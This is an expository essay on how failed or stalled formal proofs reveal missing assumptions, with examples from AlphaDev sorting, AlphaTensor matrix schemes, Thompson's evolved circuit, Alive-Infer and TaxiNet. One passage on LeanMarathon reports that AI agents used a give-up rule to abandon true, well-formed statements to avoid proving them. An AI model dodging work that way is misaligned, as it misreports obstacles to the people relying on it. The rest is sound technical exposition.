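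Evenness repaired both proofs about the counter. In the induction proof, where the model was exact, it strengthened an invariant that was too weak, and here it restored information that the model had lost. Neither repair adds an assumption, because evenness follows from how the counter works. The motor's limit of g < 1.4 has to be an assumption because nothing in the design implies it.

### When the checker gives up

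A timeout or an "unknown" is not evidence against the claim. *Quokka* (2025), a study of invariants written by language models, examined 50 timeouts by hand. In one, the proposed invariant was only that two variables were equal. This was correct and easy to prove, but the solver still ran out of time.

*How Testing Helps to Diagnose Proof Failures* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a proof that fails because the prover lacks a lemma. A C program works on lists that start with 0 and in which each entry exceeds the previous one by at most 1. Counting positions from 0, the entry at position i is therefore at most i, so adding 1 to it cannot exceed the largest integer the machine can store. Proving this bound requires induction along the list, which the prover does not do by itself. If someone supplies the bound as a lemma, the prover completes the rest, but the lemma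 needs its own proof.

To check that the prover was the problem, the researchers limited the lists to fewer than five entries and generated tests for every path through the program. No test failed, so the proof probably failed because the prover was too weak. The program might still fail on a longer list, and only a proof of the original claim, with no limit on length, would rule that out.

*Diversifying to Verify* (2026) reports 138 programs that passed their tests but remained unproved after two rounds of repair. For one of them, the researchers proved the last open goal by adding helper lemmas by hand, without changing the program or weakening the specification. Some of the other failures involved loop invariants that were too weak, so the 138 do not all have the same cause.

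### Using tests to classify failures

Petiot and colleagues also built a tool that classifies proof failures automatically. Two of their toy programs show why the prover's message is not enough. In both, a function f must increase x by at least 2 by calling another function, g. The contract of g, its formal description, states only that g increases x by at least 1. f is wrong in the first program, where g adds 1, and right in the second, where g adds 2. The prover fails at the same line in both because it checks f using g's contract, not its code.

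The tool searches for failing tests in two rounds. First it runs the real code, with every part of the specification turned into a check. If a check fails, the tool reports a *non-compliance*, meaning that the code and the specification conflict. In the second round it replaces loops and called functions with any behaviour that their contracts permit. If a check fails now but passes with the real code, the tool reports a *subcontract weakness*, meaning that a contract permits too much. If both rounds cover every path and find no failure, the tool reports *prover incapacity*. If either round is incomplete and neither finds a failure, the cause remains unknown.

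These categories are broader than the six causes. A non-compliance can be a wrong candidate, a missing assumption or a misstated claim, because a failing test cannot show whether to change the code or the specification. For example, binary search only works on a sorted list. When the researchers deleted that condition from the specification, the search failed on the list 10, −10. They class this as a non-compliance, although the code is correct and the specification is only missing an assumption. A subcontract weakness is a weak invariant if the contract belongs to a loop. If the contract belongs to a called function, it serves as a model of that function, and the model is too coarse.

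Petiot and colleagues took 26 correct C programs of 35 to 100 lines, including their specifications, and made one small change at a time, such as altering an operator or deleting part of an invariant. The prover could still prove 462 of the 2,036 altered programs. The first round of tests explained 1,347 of the remaining 1,574 failures, and the second explained another 157. Together, the two rounds classified 95.5 per cent of the failures, left 70 unexplained, and took an average of 2.2 seconds per unproved program.

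The success rate applies to faults the researchers planted in finished proofs. They note that such faults are less suitable for studying prover incapacity. They also did not alter the precondition of the function they were verifying, so the experiment does not measure how well the method detects a missing precondition.

### Unfinished proofs in mathematics

In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalised a large part of statistical learning theory, with people planning the proofs and an AI agent writing them. In three cases the agent kept reporting "sorry" and proposed ever more drastic rewrites. Eventually a person found counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were false.

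One of the three used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve. This works if the curve starts at the rectangle's height and only falls, but this curve did not have to. For instance, the sine curve from 0 to π starts at height 0, so the rectangle has area 0, but the area under the curve is 2. In all three cases, the cause was a misstated claim. The researchers recommend rechecking the statement whenever a proof stays unfinished.

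A proof attempt can also stall in this way when the theorem is true. Elsewhere in the project, the agent failed with three sets of instructions for extending an inequality to a wider class of functions. The planned argument used a library theorem that requires a nonnegative function, but t log t is negative between 0 and 1. The fourth set of instructions included a trick for shifting the function, and the agent succeeded at the first attempt. The earlier attempts failed because the agent lacked proving power, and a person supplied the missing step.

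*PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer found a missing assumption in a statistics paper before the Lean work began. The statistics paper gave a formula for the effect of a treatment when some unobserved influence is extreme. Its proof inferred how everyone would respond to the treatment from the people who received it. The paper's assumptions justify this on average, but not in the extreme cases alone. In the reviewer's counterexample, the response to treatment grows with the influence among those who were treated, but not among the others. The formula gives 3/2, while the true effect is 3/4. The paper's authors kept the formula and added the condition that the proof needed, along with several smaller ones. There are often several ways to repair a false statement, so the system leaves the choice to the author. For a program or controller, tools can sometimes compute the missing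 condition.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to formalise seven theorems from two recent papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Before trying to prove a statement, an agent looks, where possible, for a counterexample among small or extreme cases. One intermediate estimate had a logarithm on its right-hand side, and the stated conditions allowed the logarithm to be zero while the left-hand side stayed positive, which reduced the estimate to 1 ≤ 0. The estimate was false because the system had misstated the paper's claim when transcribing it.

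Another failure exposed a gap in the published proof. The proof takes an index R and defines P as the last index before R at which a sequence falls below eⁿ. It then assumes that the sequence is at least eⁿ from P + 1 to R + 1, but the sequence may also fall below eⁿ at R. For example, with R = 10 and P = 7, the proof would rely on the bound from 8 to 11 even though it fails at 10. The repair allows P to equal R. In that case only R + 1 remains to be covered, and the choice of R already guarantees the bound there. This failure also came from a misstated claim, this time in the source, where an intermediate claim was false as stated although the theorem was true.

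Transcription errors were more common than gaps in the sources. In the largest run, LeanMarathon attributed 26 of 32 defects to its own formal version and 6 to the paper. An earlier version of the system let agents give up on a statement if they expected its proof to exceed a certain length, and some used this rule to give up when nothing was wrong with the statement. Agents must now name a concrete defect before giving up.

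A formalisation found errors that AI reviewers had missed. *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026) studies two kinds of collections of modules, which are algebraic objects. The conjecture is that, in a certain setting, there are equally many collections of each kind at every size. Enomoto and several AI systems had proved some cases, and several independent AI reviews had found no gaps in the arguments for sizes three and four. On 1 August 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol's formalisation of the work in Lean exposed gaps in both arguments. The model repaired them, and both results survived. Of the six causes, a weak invariant is the closest match, because the conclusions were true but the original steps did not prove them.

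## Why can a failed proof expose an assumption nobody wrote down?

Of the six causes of failure, a missing assumption reveals the most about a candidate, because it is part of the reason the design works. An optimiser doesn't supply that reason. A failed proof can supply some of it, by the following argument:

1. A checker uses only the assumptions that someone has stated.
2. The candidate worked in every case that the optimiser tried.
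3. Unless this was luck, something true of those cases made the candidate work.
4. A counterexample satisfies every stated assumption, yet the candidate fails there, so whatever made it work must be absent.

The candidate therefore relies on a condition that the stated assumptions do not imply. For the motor controller, that condition is g < 1.4. The tuned gain worked at a strength of 0.7 but failed at 1.5, which the assumptions permit.

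A condition that guarantees success cannot hold in a case of failure, so an engineer can use a counterexample to test guesses about the unwritten assumption. A condition that explains the successes must be true in the cases that worked and false in the counterexample. For the motor, both g < 1.4 and g < 1 pass this test, so a single counterexample is rarely enough to identify the assumption.

A proof can also fail without a counterexample. A proof assistant usually breaks a claim into smaller claims, called subgoals, and the attempt may stop at one that does not follow from the stated assumptions. The missing condition is often visible in that subgoal. For the motor, the attempt stops at g < 1.4, which is the hidden assumption.

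### A sorting shortcut that fails on its own

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that builds programs one processor instruction at a time. Its objective rewards programs for giving correct outputs on a set of test inputs and for being short or fast. For sorting three numbers, the test inputs cover every possible order. AlphaDev found a program of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The researchers then searched a space of roughly 10³² programs by brute force, with rules for skipping many of them, and proved that no shorter one exists.

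The human version is a sorting network, a fixed series of comparators. Each comparator compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The first one handles the second and third positions. If we call the three numbers after this step A, B and C, the other two comparators turn them into

min(A, B, C), max(min(A, C), B), max(A, C).

AlphaDev's program computes the first output as min(A, B), which saves one instruction.

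Suppose an engineer gives a checker only this shortcut, with the claim that min(A, B) = min(A, B, C) for all A, B and C. The claim is false when A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, because the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The shortened segment then returns 2, 3, 2, so it loses the 1 and duplicates the 2.

The full program nevertheless sorts 2, 3, 1 correctly. The first comparator swaps the 3 and the 1, so the shortcut receives A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3, and the program returns 1, 2, 3. As Mankowitz and colleagues explain, the first comparator guarantees B ≤ C, which makes the shortcut safe. Even exhaustive tests of the whole program could not reveal this dependence, because the shortcut never receives an input with B > C in those tests.

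The condition B ≤ C is enough, but the claim needs less. Since min(A, B, C) is the smaller of min(A, B) and C, the two sides agree exactly when min(A, B) ≤ C. This is the weakest sufficient condition, because it covers every case in which the claim is true. The six orders of three different numbers show how the two conditions differ:

| A, B, C | min(A, B) | min(A, B, C) | B ≤ C? | min(A, B) ≤ C? |
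|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | no | no |

The hidden assumption depends on which claim the engineer tries to prove. With inputs A = 1, B = 3 and C = 2, the shortcut finds the right minimum even though B is greater than C, but the whole segment returns 1, 3, 2, which is not in order. If the claim is that the segment sorts its three inputs, the weakest condition is B ≤ C. Sorted output requires both min(A, B) ≤ C and B ≤ max(A, C). If A ≤ C, the second requirement becomes B ≤ C. If A > C, the first can hold only if B ≤ C.

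AlphaDev found a similar saving inside a network that sorts eight numbers, where it replaced max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)). For A = 3, B = 1, C = 4 and D = 2, the original gives 2 and the replacement gives 3. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, the rest of the network guarantees D ≥ min(A, C), which rules this case out. Again, the condition is stronger than necessary, because the formulas also agree whenever B ≥ min(A, C).

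The researchers translated AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM's widely used standard library, libc++, adopted them. The new routines were up to 70 per cent faster on sequences of five numbers and about 1.7 per cent faster on sequences of more than 250,000. A programmer who copied the shortcut into other code would have to ensure that B ≤ C there too.

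### A matrix scheme that needs 1 + 1 = 0

The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of 16 numbers, takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme for 2×2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) reports that another DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, found a scheme with 47. It works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

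A small formula shows how this arithmetic can save a multiplication. Computing a² + b² normally takes two multiplications. Modulo 2, one is enough, because (a + b)² = a² + b². Over the integers, an attempt to prove the same formula leaves a term behind:

(a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab.

The remaining subgoal is 2ab = 0. It is false when a = b = 1, where the two formulas give 4 and 2. It is always true modulo 2, because 2 = 0 there. The leftover term therefore shows that the shortcut relies on arithmetic in which 2 = 0.

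A matrix scheme has the same structure on a larger scale. Each of its products multiplies a combination of entries from one matrix by a combination of entries from the other, and each entry of the result is a combination of these products. To verify the scheme, one expands the products and compares coefficients. For 4×4 matrices this gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, and if they all hold, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices. If an equation holds only modulo 2, its two sides may differ by any even number, and over the integers that difference remains as an error, like 2ab.

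A formula that is correct modulo 2 can fail over the integers, and sometimes changing a sign fixes it. For example, (a + b)² equals a² − b² modulo 2, because +1 and −1 are the same number there. This fails over the integers, but changing one sign gives (a + b)(a − b), which equals a² − b². *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019) reports that suitable signs existed for almost all of its modulo-2 schemes, though a few had none.

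*Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) describes the more general repair, Hensel lifting. A program solves a system of linear equations to find even corrections to the coefficients that make the scheme correct modulo 4, then another to find multiples of 4 that make it correct modulo 8, and so on. It then looks for whole numbers or fractions that match the result. If the first system has no solution, no integer coefficients with the same remainders modulo 2 can work. The formula for a² + b² fails at this first stage because, as long as the coefficients of a² and b² are correct, the coefficient of ab is 2 modulo 4 when it should be 0.

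Real schemes can fail in the same way. For multiplying 4×5 by 5×5 matrices, *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025) reports modulo-2 schemes with 74 and 75 multiplications, none of which can be lifted, though some with 76 can. For other matrix sizes, the search does lead to schemes that work over every field, meaning every number system in which one can divide by anything except zero. Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, searched modulo 2 among symmetric schemes, which are easier to lift, and found schemes for all fields with 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6.

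In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices in other number systems with 48 multiplications. It uses complex numbers, which include a number i with i² = −1. The small formula's counterpart here is a² + b² = (a + ib)(a − ib), which also needs only one multiplication but requires that i exists instead of that 2 = 0.

In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) then removed the need for i. They found a change of coordinates that made all the coefficients rational while keeping the scheme correct and the number of multiplications the same. The new scheme assumes that the number system contains 1/2. The abstract describes it as working in any ring (a system with addition and multiplication) except those where 1 + 1 = 0. This is slightly too broad, because 1 + 1 is not 0 in arithmetic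 modulo 4, but no number there gives 1 when multiplied by 2.

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still listed 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications for both complex and rational arithmetic. All these schemes also assume exact arithmetic. With rounding, mathematically equivalent schemes can differ in accuracy. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, give a variant whose error bound grows with the matrix size n as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for their earlier version.

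For very large n×n matrices, the growth rate of the number of operations matters most. AlphaTensor's scheme, applied repeatedly to blocks, takes a number of operations that grows as n^2.778. An OpenAI preprint puts the best possible exponent at exactly 2.25 over every field, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*. That exponent doesn't determine the smallest number of multiplications needed for 4×4 matrices.

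### An evolved circuit that was not digital

In both of these cases the model was exact, and a mathematician could write down the missing condition. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit for which the usual model was wrong. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output high for one and low for the other. It used a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections software can reconfigure. It had no clock, and each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the waves.

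Thompson ran an evolutionary search on the chip itself, with a population of 50 designs. He scored each design by comparing its average output voltage for the two tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best design appeared to work perfectly, and only 32 of its cells contributed.

Nobody tried to prove this circuit correct, but a proof in a digital model would have failed. While the input is high, every logic value in the circuit soon settles and then stays constant. In a digital model, these values are the circuit's whole state, so a long pulse and a short one that start from the same output must leave the circuit in the same state and lead to the same output. On the real chip, the output within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse depends on how long the pulse lasted. Digital simulations with many delays and capacitances never reproduced this behaviour, and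 a copy built from separate small chips did not work either.

So a checker using the digital model would reject a circuit that works. It would also approve harmful changes. Some of the 32 cells have no connection through which they could affect the output, so in the model, holding their outputs constant makes no difference. When Thompson did this on the chip, performance got worse, and for one cell it got much worse. He suggested that these cells affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

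The design also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked across the range of about 10 °C it was exposed to during evolution, but was no longer perfect at 43.0 °C, with a light bulb next to the chip, or at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open. Its score fell by about 7 per cent on another region of the same chip. Both dependencies are hidden assumptions, and the digital model has no variable for either.

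### Lakatos and hidden lemmas

The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a related argument about human proofs in *Proofs and Refutations*, published as a series of articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976. In it, a class discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof removes one face, stretches the remaining surface flat, and counts the parts of the resulting drawing.

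The class then considers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 4. The proof fails at the flattening step because the outer and inner surfaces are separate and can't be stretched into a single sheet.

Lakatos uses the term *hidden lemma* for a step that a proof uses but does not state. His remedy is to find the step that the counterexample breaks and make it a condition of the theorem. Euler's formula then applies to polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed, just as the sorting claim applies to inputs with B ≤ C. One of the students prefers to redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube no longer counts. This saves the formula but does not help explain why it holds. Similarly, excluding only the case 2, 3, 1 from the sorting claim would leave the claim false,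 because 3, 2, 1 fails for the same reason.

However, Lakatos has a firmer starting point than someone with an optimised candidate. If a proof's conclusion is false and its reasoning is otherwise valid, at least one of its steps must be false, so there is an error to find. An optimised candidate has a record of success but no proof, and there may be no general reason for its success.

### Several assumptions can repair the same proof

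Even when an unstated assumption rules out a counterexample, the counterexample doesn't uniquely determine that assumption. For the sorting shortcut, B ≤ C and A ≤ C both rule out the input 2, 3, 1, and either one makes the proof of the minimum claim succeed. Each claim has a unique weakest condition, which covers exactly the cases where the claim holds, but that condition can be hard to simplify and may only restate the claim. Engineers usually need a condition that some other part of the system can guarantee. For AlphaDev's program, that condition is B ≤ C, because a comparator enforces it.

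More than one assumption can also make the formula (a + b)² = a² + b² true. If the order of multiplication can matter, expanding the left side gives the extra terms ab + ba, which equal 2ab only when ab = ba. They sum to zero if ab = ba and 2 = 0, or if ba = −ab. In the quaternions, which extend the complex numbers, ij = −ji, so (i + j)² = i² + j² even though 2 is not 0.

Lifting matrix schemes involves a similar choice, because the equations usually have many solutions. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* notes that some lead to integers and others to large fractions. Each denominator adds the assumption that one can divide by it. For multiplying 2×5 by 5×8 matrices, *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports a lifted scheme that needs 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. The scheme is correct for rational numbers but does not work modulo 3, where 1/3 does not exist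 because 3 = 0.

### The prover may have missed a step

Without a counterexample, an unproved subgoal is weak evidence of a missing assumption. Suppose the engineer has stated B ≤ C, but the prover has no rule that min(A, B) ≤ B. The prover stops at the subgoal min(A, B) ≤ C, which looks like a hidden assumption but already follows from B ≤ C. Adding it as an assumption would leave the claim true, but someone would then have to guarantee it separately, which is unnecessary.

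To find out, the engineer can search for a case where the stated assumptions hold but the subgoal fails. If B ≤ C is assumed, no such case exists, and a short lemma completes the proof. Without this assumption, the search immediately finds the case 2, 3, 1. The engineer can also check whether an assumption is needed by removing it and searching for a counterexample to the original claim.

### The success may have been luck

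Suppose a program should add two whole numbers but multiplies them instead, and it passes its only tests, 0 + 0 and 2 + 2. The weakest condition for it to be correct is ab = a + b, or (a − 1)(b − 1) = 1. For whole numbers, this holds only when both are 0 or both are 2. The condition explains the program's success, but it covers only the two tested cases. In the motor example, by contrast, a single tested strength led to a condition that covers every strength from 0.5 up to 1.4.

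Optimisation makes it more likely that a wrong design will pass by luck, because it selects for designs that pass. A wrong candidate with an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all ten about once in 1,024 attempts, so a search through a million such candidates would find nearly a thousand that pass. In Thompson's first generation, the best design produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and measurement noise gave it a score slightly above zero.

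Exhaustive tests rule out the possibility that a candidate passed by chance on the cases they cover. AlphaDev explored up to 12 million programs, but a program that sorts every ordering of three numbers has not passed by chance. When tests are not exhaustive, the engineer can try the candidate on new cases that satisfy the proposed condition, and any failure shows that the condition does not guarantee success. A proof under that condition goes further, because it gives a reason that does not depend on the tests.

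### The model may have no words for the condition

A counterexample consists of values for the variables in the model. A digital model of Thompson's circuit has no variable for temperature, so no counterexample from it could include a temperature. We can still learn from the failure that the circuit retains information about the pulse while all its logic values stay constant. The physical quantity responsible is still unknown, but it may involve a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

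Worse, the proof may succeed and leave the assumption hidden. If the two averaging programs were modeled with ordinary whole numbers, the condition a + b ≤ 255 would never appear, because those numbers can't overflow. Only a failure of the real program, or a better model, could reveal it. Thompson likewise found the dependence on temperature by warming and cooling the chip.

### When a failure locates the assumption

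We can reasonably say a failed proof has located an assumption when the real candidate fails on the counterexample, adding a condition makes the proof succeed, and that condition held in the cases where the candidate worked. The sorting shortcut meets all three criteria with B ≤ C. To call a condition *the* assumption behind a claim, we must also show that it is the weakest condition that suffices, as min(A, B) ≤ C is for the minimum.

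The unwritten assumption in AlphaTensor's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications is that 1 + 1 = 0. All 4,096 equations hold under that assumption, but as written they do not all hold over the integers. The assumption is specific to this scheme, so another scheme with 47 multiplications might still work for complex numbers.

Until the repaired proof succeeds, a failure only narrows the search for the missing assumption. A counterexample rules out every candidate assumption that is true in it. Many candidates may remain, and algorithms exist for choosing among them. An unproved subgoal without a counterexample shows where to look but rules out no candidates. The failure of the digital model of Thompson's circuit ruled out any explanation based on logic values alone, and the rest of the search had to take place on the chip.

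## How can the missing assumption be computed?

A failed proof leaves a well-defined problem. Let P stand for everything the engineer has already assumed and G for the goal, which does not follow from P. The task is to find an extra assumption A such that

- P and A can both be true at once,
- P and A together imply G.

Logicians call this *abduction*, reasoning back from a conclusion to premises that would support it.

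The tuned motor controller shows why these two conditions are not enough. P holds when the strength g is between 0.5 and 1.5 and the error isn't zero, and G holds when the error shrinks at every step.

| Possible A | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| g > 2 | It contradicts P, so no motor satisfies both |
| The error shrinks at every step | It repeats the goal |
| g = 0.7 | It covers only the test-bench motor |
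| g < 1.4 | Nothing: it covers every motor that works, and a factory can measure g |

The answer in the second row, A = G, meets both conditions whenever P and G are compatible, but the engineer learns nothing from it. A useful assumption is weak enough to exclude few good cases, simple enough to understand, and possible to check while the system is in use.

The weakest possible answer is always "if P then G", which only restates the problem, so engineers limit what can appear in A. The factory can measure a motor's strength but not every error the motor will have to correct, so A may refer to g but must work for every x, as g < 1.4 does. Similarly, a compiler can use only information available at compile time, and a safety monitor can use only its sensor readings.

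### Working backwards through a program

The weakest sufficient assumption about a program's inputs is called the *weakest precondition*. It holds for exactly those inputs for which the program finishes and meets its requirement. One computes it by working backwards from the requirement, replacing each variable with the expression the program assigned to it.

Consider a program with two lines and the requirement that z is at most 20 at the end:

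1. If x < 0, set y to −x. Otherwise, set y to x + 3.
2. Set z to 2y.

Working backward through line 2 turns z ≤ 20 into 2y ≤ 20, or y ≤ 10. Line 1 then gives two cases. For negative x, we need −x ≤ 10, so x ≥ −10. For nonnegative x, we need x + 3 ≤ 10, so x ≤ 7. The weakest precondition is therefore −10 ≤ x ≤ 7. The inputs −11 and 8 are just outside it, and both give z = 22.

Each branch in a program can double the number of cases, so twenty branches in a row can produce about a million. A loop is harder because nobody knows in advance how many times to go back through it. The engineer then needs an invariant, which brings back the difficulties of induction.

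### Removing assumptions that a proof doesn't need

An engineer may also have more assumptions than an SMT solver's proof needs. An *unsatisfiable core* is a subset of the assumptions and the negated goal that has no solution. It is minimal if dropping any one condition would allow a solution.

Suppose the list for the motor is x ≠ 0, x ≤ 100, g ≥ 0.5, g < 1.4, g ≤ 1.5 and the negated goal, "the error does not shrink". We can drop conditions one at a time and ask the solver again:

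- Without x ≤ 100 there is still no solution, so it can go. The same is true of g ≤ 1.5.
- Without x ≠ 0, an error of zero is a solution.
- Without g ≥ 0.5, g = 0 is a solution, because the motor never moves.
- Without g < 1.4, g = 2 is a solution.
- Without the negated goal, x = 1 and g = 1 is a solution.

The last four conditions tested form a minimal core. They are the negated goal and three of the five assumptions, so the proof needs only those three assumptions. If the solver finds a core without the negated goal, the assumptions contradict each other and the proof is vacuous.

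There can be more than one minimal core. If the list also contained a supplier's guarantee that g ≤ 1.3, the core could include either that or g < 1.4, depending on the order of deletion. Deletion also doesn't weaken the conditions that remain, so this core includes g ≥ 0.5 even though g > 0 would be enough.

### Fast code with conditions attached

A superoptimiser searches for the fastest program that does the same job as an existing one. In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) did this for machine code without loops. Their random search scored each program on correctness and speed.

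Requiring new code to match the old on every input can rule out the fastest code. Suppose a loop adds 1 to each of n numbers, and a faster version handles four numbers at a time. The two versions give the same result when n is a multiple of 4. For n = 6, the faster version also changes two numbers beyond the end of the list. Without information about n, a compiler has to include extra instructions for leftover numbers, even if n is always a multiple of 4 in practice.

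*Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2015) presents a superoptimiser that can use such conditions. It works on kernels, the small pieces of code in which high-performance programs spend much of their time. The researchers had to find useful conditions and then prove that two programs with loops agree whenever the conditions hold. They combined testing with decision procedures, which are algorithms like those inside an SMT solver, and abstract interpretation, which derives facts that are true of every run.

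The resulting x86 programs were often several times faster than those from production compilers. Some of that advantage may come from the conditions, since an ordinary compiler isn't given them. The caller of the faster kernel then has to guarantee that the conditions hold.

### Preconditions for compiler rewrites

LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, contains hundreds of peephole optimisations, which replace a few instructions with simpler ones. Many are correct only for certain constants, so the compiler tests a precondition before applying them. Alive, a language and checker for these rewrites, uses an SMT solver to look for a case in which the precondition holds but the new code does something that the old code could not. *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (Lopes, Menendez and colleagues, 2015) reports that eight of the more than 300 LLVM optimisations translated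 into Alive were wrong. *Practical Verification of Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (Lopes, Menendez and colleagues, 2018) reports a total of 23 bugs.

One of the bugs was in how LLVM rewrote code that multiplies X by 2^C and then divides by a constant D. If D was a multiple of 2^C, LLVM replaced both operations with a single division of X by D/2^C. Alive found a counterexample in signed four-bit arithmetic, which holds the numbers −8 to 7, so 2³ wraps around from 8 to −8. With X = −1, C = 3 and D = −8, the original code computes −1 × 8 = −8, divides by −8 and returns 1. The rewrite divides X by −8/−8 = 1 and returns −1. The precondition should also have required 2^C to fit in the signed range, which for four bits means that C is at most 2.

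Finding such a condition by hand can take a long time. *ALIVE-INFER* (Menendez and Nagarakatte, 2017) describes a proposed LLVM rewrite that merged two comparisons into one. Its precondition was a single test, and Alive found a counterexample. After several revisions, the developer had a correct precondition of six tests, but it ruled out many cases in which the rewrite would have been correct.

Alive-Infer computes a rewrite's preconditions from examples. Each example fixes the number types and the constants, which the compiler knows, and leaves the run-time values open. An example is good if the rewrite is correct for every run-time value and bad otherwise. The tool looks for a formula that separates the good examples from the bad, and an SMT solver then searches for cases that the formula misclassifies.

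Menendez (2018), in *Practical formal techniques and tools for developing LLVM's peephole optimizations*, uses a rewrite that combines two shifts into one. Suppose the original code shifts an 8-bit number left by C₁ places and then by C₂ places, where both are between 0 and 7. The rewrite shifts it once by C₁ + C₂. In LLVM a single shift of 8 or more has no defined result, whereas the two separate shifts would simply give 0. A simplified run of the method could go like this:

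1. The tool starts with the good examples (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the bad example (5, 4).
2. It tries C₁ < 4. The solver returns (3, 7), which satisfies the formula but is bad, since the total shift is 10.
3. It tries "C₁ < 4 and C₂ < 5". The solver finds no bad case that satisfies this, so the precondition is correct. But it excludes (5, 1), which is good. The tool reports the formula as a *partial* precondition and adds (5, 1) to the examples.
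4. It tries C₁ + C₂ < 8. The solver finds no bad case that satisfies it and no good case that it excludes, so this is the weakest precondition.

Of the 417 optimisations in the Alive collection, 174 have a precondition. Menendez and Nagarakatte report that Alive-Infer found the weakest precondition for 133 of these within 1,000 seconds, and at least a partial one for 164. For 73 optimisations, the inferred precondition was weaker than the one in the collection, so the compiler could apply the optimisation more often.

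The weakest precondition can be long, and the compiler has to evaluate it everywhere the rewrite might apply, which slows compilation. Alive-Infer therefore also offers developers shorter, stronger conditions.

The researchers also applied Alive-Infer to rewrites found by search. Souper, a superoptimiser for LLVM, produces rewrites for particular constants, much as the motor's tuning produced a gain for one particular strength. Of 71 such rewrites that Alive could express in general form, Alive-Infer found preconditions for 54. Each of these preconditions turned a rewrite for particular constants into a rule that a compiler could use elsewhere.

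### What a vision network has to get right

The missing assumption may also concern a component that nobody can model precisely. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental system for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

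The researchers first checked the controller with perfect estimates and found no errors. They then removed the camera and the network from the model and allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. The aircraft was no longer safe, so they computed the weakest assumption on the sequence of estimates that would make it safe.

In their coarsest model, the aircraft is left of the centre line, near it or right of it, and points left, straight ahead or right. Suppose it starts near the line, pointing straight ahead, but the network places it on the left. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to the right side of the taxiway, pointing right. Going straight would now take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the permitted angle. The next estimate must therefore make the controller turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates do so:

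- right of the line, pointing right, which is correct;
- right of the line, pointing straight ahead;
- near the line, pointing right.

The last two are wrong but harmless.

The algorithm finds all such restrictions by working backwards, as when computing a weakest precondition. It marks the unsafe states, then every state from which the system can reach an unsafe state without waiting for a new estimate. Next it groups the situations that the same sequence of estimates could have produced, and treats a group as unsafe if any member is. It then deletes the unsafe groups, and what remains is the assumption.

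For the coarsest model, which has three distance intervals, the assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With 101 intervals, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and took 81.5 seconds to compute. The assumption is small because the model is deterministic. The estimates determine the steering commands, which determine where the aircraft goes, so the 7 states are the 7 combinations of position and direction the aircraft can reach. The assumption therefore depends on the real aircraft responding to commands as the model does.

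Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, so they suggest using the assumption as a requirement when training and testing the network. For example, the network could be required to give one of the three harmless estimates, which is easier than always giving the correct one.

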